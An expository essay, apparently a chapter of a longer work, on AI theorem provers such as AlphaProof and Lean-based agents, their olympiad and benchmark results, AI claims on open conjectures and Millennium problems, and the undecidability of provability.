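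AlphaProof, which the maintainers of Formal Conjectures run to look for faulty statements, treats proving as a game of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it joins a language model to AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go. Jiang and colleagues describe how AlphaProof learns both which moves to suggest and how promising a position is. A tree search uses both to follow many lines of play, spending most of its time on those that look likely to end in a proof.

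### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof gets better at this through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system attempts a task many times, is rewarded when it succeeds, and changes so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward comes from Lean, which either accepts a finished proof or rejects it, much as a chess system's reward comes from winning games.

Such training needs a huge supply of problems, and people had written too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore first trained a version of its general model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and ran about a million problems through it. The translations didn't need to include proofs, because the system being trained would learn by searching for them.

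AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, where a disproof is a proof of the statement's negation. Allowing disproofs makes the training tolerant of misformalization. If a translation leaves out a hypothesis and the resulting statement is false, the system can still learn from a correct disproof. Such an error would spoil the answer to an open problem, but it does little harm in training because the practice statements don't have to match the original problems.

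Whenever the search found a proof that Lean accepted, DeepMind trained the language model further on it, and the improved model could solve harder problems. DeepMind repeated this process for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

With a reward like this, a failed attempt gets no reward, however close it came, so the system learns nothing from a problem far beyond its ability. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore train only on problems that their prover solves in one to five of eight attempts. An attempt is rewarded only if the proof compiles and matches the statement, so the prover can't get the reward by proving something easier. Jiang and colleagues describe another project that makes the reward less all-or-nothing by having Lean identify the valid steps and where the proof first went wrong.

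A checker is useful in training even when it isn't used to give rewards. Before any reinforcement learning, Leang and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples from a collection of about 800,000 verified by Lean, going from easy to hard. Reinforcement learning then added only a modest gain, which they attributed to the quality of the examples. Lean seems to have helped their prover more by filtering wrong proofs out of the training data than by providing rewards.

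AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. For each problem, it generated variations and trained on the proofs it found for them until it could solve the original. The system created these variations itself, but only to help solve a problem that people had given it. For the 1988 Putnam problem, for instance, natural variations would fix a at 2 or 3. The values 1, b − 1 and 1 work for a = 2, and the values 2, b − 1 and 1 work for a = 3. A prover that has practised on both is more likely to try a − 1 in the general case.

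The method does not set how long this practice lasts. At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. They did not solve two of the six problems, so work on those must have stopped for some reason other than success.

### What AlphaProof can act on

AlphaProof fits premise 4 about as well as a system can, because every action it takes is a proof step inside Lean. It doesn't browse the web or write to anyone. If a step is invalid, Lean returns an error and AlphaProof tries another.

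But AlphaProof could work entirely in Lean in 2024 only because others handled the steps outside it. People translated the contest problems by hand, since this time a mistranslation would have mattered. Four of the six problems also asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. Problem 2 asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). AlphaProof could prove this only after the answer had been proposed.

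A reader in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quotes DeepMind's explanation that another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced hundreds of candidate answers for these problems and could run Python programs to do so. The correct answer was always among the candidates. The restriction to Lean therefore applied to the prover, but people and a model that could run code also contributed to the results.

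### From specialised provers to general models

General language models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude can write proofs in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language first. These models have also learned from far more mathematics than exists in Lean. However, they produce plausible but wrong steps, and no kernel checks their proofs. DeepMind tried such a system alongside AlphaProof on the 2024 problems, and by 2025 DeepMind was relying on Gemini. A reader in Wieser's thread asked whether that meant AlphaProof's approach had fallen behind general models, but got no answer.

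Developers can also connect a general model to Lean without giving it special training. In the simplest agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file. Lean tries to compile the file after each turn, and if that fails, the error message goes into the model's next input. When an attempt ends with `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next attempt starts from there. The agent stores its lessons in these comments, which anyone can read, whereas AlphaProof stores what it learns by changing the model itself.

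On nine open problems, the simple agent did as well as a more elaborate one that could use AlphaProof, though the simple agent cost more on the hardest of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the field is moving from specially trained systems to simple loops as general models improve.

How well such loops work depends on the model and how long it can keep trying. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models on 200 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses. Each model could search Mathlib, run Lean code and submit a proof, with at most 40 turns per problem. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, proving 33.5 per cent of the theorems, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5 per cent.

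Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, but their failures are still instructive. Some models kept searching the library for lemmas that don't exist. The stronger models tended to run code early and use Lean's feedback, but GPT 5 did fairly well with very few runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly despite running a great deal of code. The limits were also tight. Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $1.34 per problem, and provers with far larger budgets have done much better on other collections.

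### The Olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem from the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model proposes extra points to add to the figure, and a second program works out what follows from them. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. DeepMind itself arranged for the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers to grade the solutions by the Olympiad's rules. Myers had chaired the committee that selected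 that year's problems. AlphaProof took up to three days, however, which is longer than students get.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems. According to *Premieră mondială* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, while five students had perfect scores. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, but OpenAI's score was the company's own claim, based on grading by former medallists.

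AI systems first achieved perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had solved all six problems, which only 7 of the 666 human contestants managed. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), which draws on the news agency France Presse, reports that, according to Xiaohongshu, the organisers graded the solutions and the rules forbade human help during the test. Jurnalul also describes both results as officially graded. Both reports rely on the companies' announcements, but the organisers could easily contradict a false claim about official grading.

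Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. These scores are much weaker evidence because Das ran the test himself. Jurnalul also reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, which means that Claude graded both an Anthropic model and its competitors.

Who graded a proof matters much less when it is written in Lean than when it is written in ordinary language, where the grade is the only sign that the proof is correct. In December 2025 the company Axiom Math unofficially entered its prover in that year's Putnam Competition and published the Lean files. By the company's account in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the prover solved 8 of the 12 problems before the competition ended and the other 4 over the following days. Anyone can check the proofs and compare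 the formal statements with the exam paper. The files don't show when the prover found each proof or whether anyone helped it, so readers have to take the company's word on those points.

### PutnamBench and the cost of a perfect score

A contest has only a few problems a year, so developers also test provers on large collections of old ones. One of these, miniF2F, has 244 test problems, mostly from school competitions and courses. In the results that Jiang and colleagues collected, the score rises from 29.2 per cent in 2021 to 99.6 per cent in July 2025, when ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved all but one of the problems. The provers' budgets vary too much to rank them fairly by these scores. Leang and colleagues found that every prover they tested did worse when they altered the problems slightly. Some of the alterations make a statement more general, so the new problems may be harder, but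 the drop is still a reason for caution about the original scores.

PutnamBench is harder. It contains 672 Putnam problems in Lean, and its makers left out the proofs so that models couldn't learn them in training. About 60 per cent of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The benchmark keeps those answers separate from the problem statements, so testers can choose whether to give them to the prover. In July 2024, according to a post in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, all the methods its makers had tried solved only 1 of the 640 Lean problems it then contained.

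Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover had solved all 672 of the benchmark's problems by 25 August 2026, up from the 668 the company reported in January. The company sent the proofs to the benchmark's makers for verification. It had trained Aleph specially to prove that computer code is correct, so Aleph isn't a purely general model, but it got no special training for competition mathematics.

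The perfect score took a lot of computing. The company first ran Aleph with a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved ones with $300 and then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500. The average proof took about six hours and cost $74, and the slowest took more than 69 hours. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and in one case 37,061 times. The largest version of Pythagoras-Prover, which makes a few dozen separate attempts and doesn't use Lean's error messages to correct them, solved 93 of the same problems. The two systems differ in other ways, but persistence and feedback probably explain much of the gap.

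Aleph also found 28 problems whose Lean statement didn't match the English one. It proposed corrections, people at the company checked each by hand, and the benchmark's makers accepted them all. So even on an exam, the prover partly determined what it had to prove.

### Why competitions are the most bounded case

The committee that sets a competition problem already has a solution, so anyone searching for one knows that it exists and, if the problem is worded "prove that", that the statement is true. An open conjecture may be false, so a prover has to divide its effort between trying to prove it and trying to disprove it. Test designers usually prefer problems with known solutions. Lean's new public leaderboard for AI provers, for example, asks for hard problems, preferably ones with a published solution in ordinary language.

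Competition solutions are also short. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the committee can only use problems that a very good student could solve and write up in that time. The Lean versions are longer, with Aleph's Putnam proofs averaging 924 lines and the longest reaching 7,598. Research proofs can be much longer, and Jiang and colleagues note that the manuscript OpenAI released on the Navier–Stokes equations runs to 166 pages. A proof on that scale needs many intermediate results that nobody has stated yet, and practice on short problems may be poor preparation for finding them. Nature Asia (2025) reported that DeepMind's researchers had noted AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

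The time limit is a contest rule and doesn't affect the mathematics. DeepMind ignored it in 2024, and Logical Intelligence raised its spending limit three times. Both had good reason to continue because they knew a proof existed. Someone working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether a proof exists and has no contest rule for when to stop.

Examiners choose the problems in a competition, and mathematicians can similarly choose conjectures for an AI system to prove in research. But unlike examiners, they don't know beforehand that a short proof exists.

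First Proof, a series of tests for AI systems, shows how much that knowledge matters. Its problems are at research level, but the mathematicians who contribute them already have complete, unpublished solutions. In the October 2026 batch, those solutions were at most twelve pages long, and each system had 24 hours for ten problems. Thirty experts graded the answers, which were in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues report that a system called ProofCouncil passed on nine problems at a total cost of $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on seven for $36. (A pass allowed for small, easily corrected errors.) The problems were still bounded like those in an exam, because the contributors had already done the uncertain part of the research, which was finding a statement both worth proving and provable in a few pages.

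If a prover spends three days on an Olympiad problem and finds nothing, its developers know that the prover fell short, because a proof exists. They couldn't conclude that from a failure on an open conjecture, which may have no proof.

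## What AI has done on open conjectures

In May 2026, AI systems began to settle conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. According to this conjecture, if a map given by polynomial formulas stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also undo it. Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three dimensions, and checking it takes only a calculation. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten more problems.

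A disproof is just as correct if it took a thousand failed attempts and a team of experts to get it. But anyone who wants to know how AI will do on the next conjecture needs to hear about the failures and the experts. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, the mathematician Terence Tao named four shortcomings of the evidence so far:

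- Reporting bias: developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- Cost: developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used.
- Human guidance: skilled mathematicians may have steered the search through prompts that nobody has published.
- Contamination: some of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

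According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), the reports on the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the ten later problems don't list which other problems the models attempted or make clear how much people guided the work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems.

### Running one agent on a whole list

The simplest way to avoid reporting bias is to attempt every problem on a list and publish the total. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this in May 2026 by running AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures library.

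The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus runs several independent copies of its simple Gemini-and-Lean loop in parallel. The full version adds AlphaProof, which any copy can call to fill in a missing piece of a proof, and a shared collection of partial proofs. Choosing which partial proofs to build on is difficult because Lean doesn't measure how close each one is to being complete. The researchers therefore had a cheaper model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and used them to decide where new attempts should start.

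The log of one session on problem 125, the question about sums of numbers with restricted digits, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. Gemini first answered no and divided the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof spent ten minutes on them and proved the easy ones, which bounded the sizes of the sets, but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. Gemini identified this lemma as too big and split off the two facts behind it, that some powers of 3 and 4 are close together and that this closeness causes gaps. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the remaining pieces in under three minutes.

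The researchers stopped a search if it had found no proof after 3,000 episodes, each a session of many turns. The full agent proved nine of the 353 statements, or about 3 per cent. The researchers put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every problem cost $300, whether or not the agent proved it, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per statement proved.

The nine statements belong to only seven problems, because the library lists the parts of a problem separately. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven problems (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. Problem 12 is still open, because the agent settled only two of its three parts. On problem 138 the agent proved only a variant, though Erdős had posed the variant too. The answer to problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density".

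The basic agent later solved the same nine statements, but this doesn't show that the two agents are equally good. The researchers tested the basic agent only on statements the full agent had already solved, so it could match the full agent but not beat it. How it would have done on the other 344 is unknown.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' second list had 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and the agent proved 44 of them. They also tried it on eight problems in algebraic geometry. Four of those were open, and it solved two, including one that had been open for about fifteen years.

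### How much depends on the choice of problems

Adamczewski gave the same 492 OEIS conjectures to general models through an agent that had little more than a command line and a text editor. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30 per cent), GPT-5.5 resolved 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22 per cent. On a random sample of 100, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44.

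That is more than three times the success rate of AlphaProof Nexus, but the comparison isn't quite even, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Tsoukalas and colleagues also had people review their 44 results for misformalization, whereas Adamczewski took the formal statements as they were and thinks at least some are probably faulty. When he rechecked the 147 proofs with Comparator, the total fell to 144.

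He gives the average cost of a solved conjecture as $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the makers of AlphaProof Nexus estimated about the same for their system. These averages include only the attempts that worked. If each of Claude's 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the cost per solution was about $127. Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the share of conjectures resolved by around ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

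Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. Gemini selected them from a longer list, with instructions to leave out famous problems. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them, and almost half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries give no references. A 30 per cent success rate may therefore mean that many of the questions were easy and nobody had tried them.

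Bloom has a similar worry about the Erdős problems on his own website. He writes that many of those AI solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that had been the subject of many papers. For FrontierMath Erdős, he therefore chose in advance problems that he considered hard and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He says the choice is personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

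The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and works without internet access or human help. In the first evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Claude Fable 5 had resolved 44 of 100 OEIS conjectures on a smaller budget, so nearly all of the difference between its two scores comes from the choice of problems.

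Astra's failed attempts cost more than the rules allowed because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the testers metered its spending at about half the true rate. Attempts that stopped at the supposed $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. To be fair to the other models, the testers counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

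That third solution is to problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, have this property, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Other sets can do slightly better. With four numbers, the powers of two go up to 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work. The largest member can't be too small, because there are 2ⁿ subsets and each needs a different sum. Erdős conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best known sets brought it down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small if n is large enough.

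The testers then made further attempts with Astra, under looser rules and often with more money, which brought the total resolved to five conjectures. Astra resolved problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and problem 126 in all four. It resolved two others in only one of three attempts each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures and resolved none of them. All this cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

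A model that fails a problem in this benchmark may have found an argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument relied on standard results that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think their scores may considerably understate the models' mathematical ability.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, according to a running list kept by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Astra's attempts account for five, two within the benchmark's rules and three outside them. The other twelve were solved in the weeks after the first results. OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October includes solutions to many of the 17. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so the total isn't any model's score.

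FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open avoid Tao's first three criticisms because their makers fixed the problems, budget and instructions beforehand and reported every result. They also largely avoid contamination, since a model cannot have memorised a complete solution to an open problem, although the key technique may already be published.

First Proof guards against contamination by using secret problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers tested four AI systems in the second round, and that at least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. Thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They considered originality and accurate citation as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions, as a journal would. Using referees lets First Proof include problems that are hard to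 state in Lean, but the results depend on the referees' judgement, and the referees have to repeat the work for each new system.

### The Navier–Stokes problem and its four versions

None of these tests allowed anything like the effort that OpenAI put into the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

In these equations, u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, but mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed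 becomes infinite within a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described a real fluid.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The official statement, by Charles Fefferman, has four versions, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Version A is that a fluid filling all of space, with no outside force, always stays smooth. Version B is the same for a fluid whose motion repeats in every direction. Version C is that a blowup can occur in all of space, and version D is that one can occur in the repeating case. Both C and D allow a smooth outside force.

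A and C could both be true because only C includes a force. A fluid might blow up when pushed in exactly the right way but never by itself. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, but the question without a force stayed open.

Allowing a force also makes a blowup easier to construct. One can write down almost any motion that speeds up without limit, put it into the first equation, and let f be whatever makes the two sides equal. Normally that f becomes infinite too, which the rules forbid. So the motion must make the other terms grow without limit but cancel almost perfectly, leaving a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the motion in the agents' solution as a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

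Much of the approach already existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built blowups by adding together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so their result fell short of what the prize requires. The missing step was to make the combined force smooth.

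### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that there were six, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that they hadn't expected the model to solve any of them. The researchers also included a few other important problems and some easier ones.

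The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a blowup.

One of the easier problems was whether solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in about 50 hours. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. When a further-trained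 version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

A group of around 10,000 agents working at once produced the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The agents on Navier–Stokes had sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write), out of about 300 billion for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. A cost of $3 million would be 10,000 times the spending limit for a model on each conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős.

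Tao's complaints about reporting bias and cost apply less to this result than to most announcements, because OpenAI said it had tried the model on every open Millennium problem, and it published figures for the effort. However, it didn't name the other important problems it tried. The agents found the proof, but people guided them by choosing the easier problems, noticing that the Euler result mattered, moving the agents and deciding which ideas to share. Nobody has shown that 10,000 agents would have solved the problem if the researchers had started them on 1 September and not intervened.

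Possible contamination led to a public dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related equations with Alpöge for almost a year, keeping their drafts in Codex. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he writes that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but it has since said that an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

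Even without private drafts, the agents had access to the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Using earlier papers is normal in research, but it means the result is evidence of what AI can do when specialists have already found the approach and one hard step remains.

### Where the Navier–Stokes proof stands

On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print in a suitable publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

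A complication appeared on 6 October. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a solution of the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem is safe, because the kernel checked the Lean version. The paper is in a weaker position. Readers had been treating the Lean certificate as a guarantee of the argument in front of them, and it guarantees a different one, so the paper now has to stand or fall on human reading. (Whether mathematicians can learn anything from either version is a separate question.)

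In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, drawing on the BBC, reported that people had still not verified the solution as confidently as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November in which they claim a blowup with no outside force. That would answer the question that OpenAI's result left open and show that version A is false. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they promised in the paper but did not include, so nobody else can fully check the claim until they release it.

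### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October, the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Hansen's finding suggests some care even with the results that have Lean proofs, because a Lean file certifies only its own theorem, and someone still has to check that the accompanying manuscript gives the same argument.

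The 722 successes would be astonishing if the model had attempted 800 problems, but much less so if it had attempted 100,000. FrontierMath Erdős partly avoids this uncertainty, because Bloom chose its 68 conjectures before the release and OpenAI had no say in the choice. Only 17 of them had solutions of any kind by the end of October, so the release settled at most a quarter. A quarter would be far more than any model solved for $300 a problem, but the effort behind the release may also have been far greater.

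Larger claims followed on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a question about how little area a needle needs to turn around, and mathematicians had previously settled it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. It released the model's output for both.

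The remaining claim concerned another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving it requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. It withheld the model's 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists assessed the result, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, the physicists checked that the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, corresponds to the problem. They published the Lean code but didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't released. The formal proof can convince outsiders that the theorem is true, but they can't tell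 from it how many other problems the model failed on or what the attempt cost.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest verification of any of these results. According to Mint, the checks included two programs, con-leche and con-ron, that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Yet the result is weak evidence of what AI can do unaided. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge directed the search towards certain avenues, while Claude developed the arguments and increasingly went beyond what he could follow. Checking the 17 million lines of Lean cannot establish how much the result depended on a number theorist knowing where to look.

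## Whether the search for a proof has a natural end

Premise 3 is that work ends when the system finds a proof or uses up its budget. The budget would be unnecessary if a prover could always determine, after enough searching, that a conjecture has no proof, because every search would then end on its own. Logicians hoped for such a method in the 1920s, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that none can exist.

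### Listing every proof

An exhaustive search will eventually find a proof of a conjecture if one exists. A formal proof is a finite piece of text, so a program can write out every possible text, from shortest to longest, and run a proof checker on each. This can take a very long time. The proof term for modus ponens, `fun P Q hp hpq => hpq hp`, has only 24 characters, but with 100 characters to choose from, the program would have to check about 10⁴⁶ shorter texts first.

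If the conjecture has no proof, the program runs forever, as a search by Robinson's resolution method can. Logicians therefore call provability semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every provable statement but may never give an answer about an unprovable one.

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), the problem of finding a procedure that always determines whether a statement can be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains the appeal of such a procedure: finding a proof brings certainty, but a mathematician who fails to find one doesn't know whether none exists or they missed it. Heinrich Behmann, who worked with Hilbert, imagined leaving the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers". The English mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that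 no such procedure existed and was glad, because it would have left mathematicians with nothing to do.

Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved Hardy right by showing that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0.

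No program can make that prediction correctly every time. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own text. The second program would print a 0 if the prediction is "never" and otherwise stop without printing one, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

The result also covers every consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and Lean is one of them.

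### No computable limit on length

Perhaps the search for a proof could stop at some maximum length. A one-line conjecture might need a proof of a thousand pages, but presumably not one of a trillion. Suppose a formula gave a limit for each length of statement, such that any provable statement of that length had a proof within the limit. A prover could then search up to the limit and, if it found nothing, stop because no proof exists.

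Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, give a short argument that there is no such formula. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of length n had a proof shorter than f(n). Then anyone could decide whether a statement is provable:

1. Measure the statement and calculate f(n).
2. List every proof shorter than that, of which there are finitely many.
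3. Answer "yes" if one of them proves the statement, and "no" otherwise.

This is the decision procedure that Church and Turing ruled out, so f can't exist. For every computable limit, some provable statement has no proof within it.

Calude and Staiger also discuss the sentence "This statement has no proof in PA that contains fewer than N symbols", where PA is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Take N to be 10¹⁰⁰, which is easy to write down but far exceeds the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe (about 10⁸⁰). If the sentence had a proof of fewer than N symbols, PA would also prove that this short proof exists, which would refute the sentence and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the sentence has no short proof. It does have a long proof, which checks every text of fewer than N symbols and confirms that none of them proves the sentence.

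In a sense, the search still has an end. Only finitely many statements have a given length, so there is a limit to how long the shortest proof of any provable one can be. In *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, Lacerda (2014) gives a limit based on the Busy Beaver function, which is the largest output a program of a given length can produce before stopping. A short program can list proofs until it finds one for a particular conjecture. If it finds one, that proof can't be longer than the Busy Beaver value for the program's length. A search that went past this value without success would therefore show that no proof exists. But no program can calculate the function in general, and it grows faster than any function a program can calculate. Lacerda acknowledges that the limit is unlikely to be known for any particular conjecture.

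Some areas of mathematics have a decision procedure, so a prover can always finish with a yes or a no. Calude and Staiger mention the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and a formal version of Euclidean geometry. The conjectures that AI systems now attempt rarely fall within these areas.

### Statements that the axioms leave open

While looking for a proof of a conjecture, a prover can also look for a proof of its negation. Turing observed that if every statement or its negation had a proof, the search would always end, because a machine that listed all provable formulas would eventually reach one or the other. But Gödel had already shown in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms.

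In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a program that lists the consequences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever. But ZFC cannot prove that the program runs forever without proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent system of this kind. ZFC also cannot prove that the program stops, unless it proves something false.

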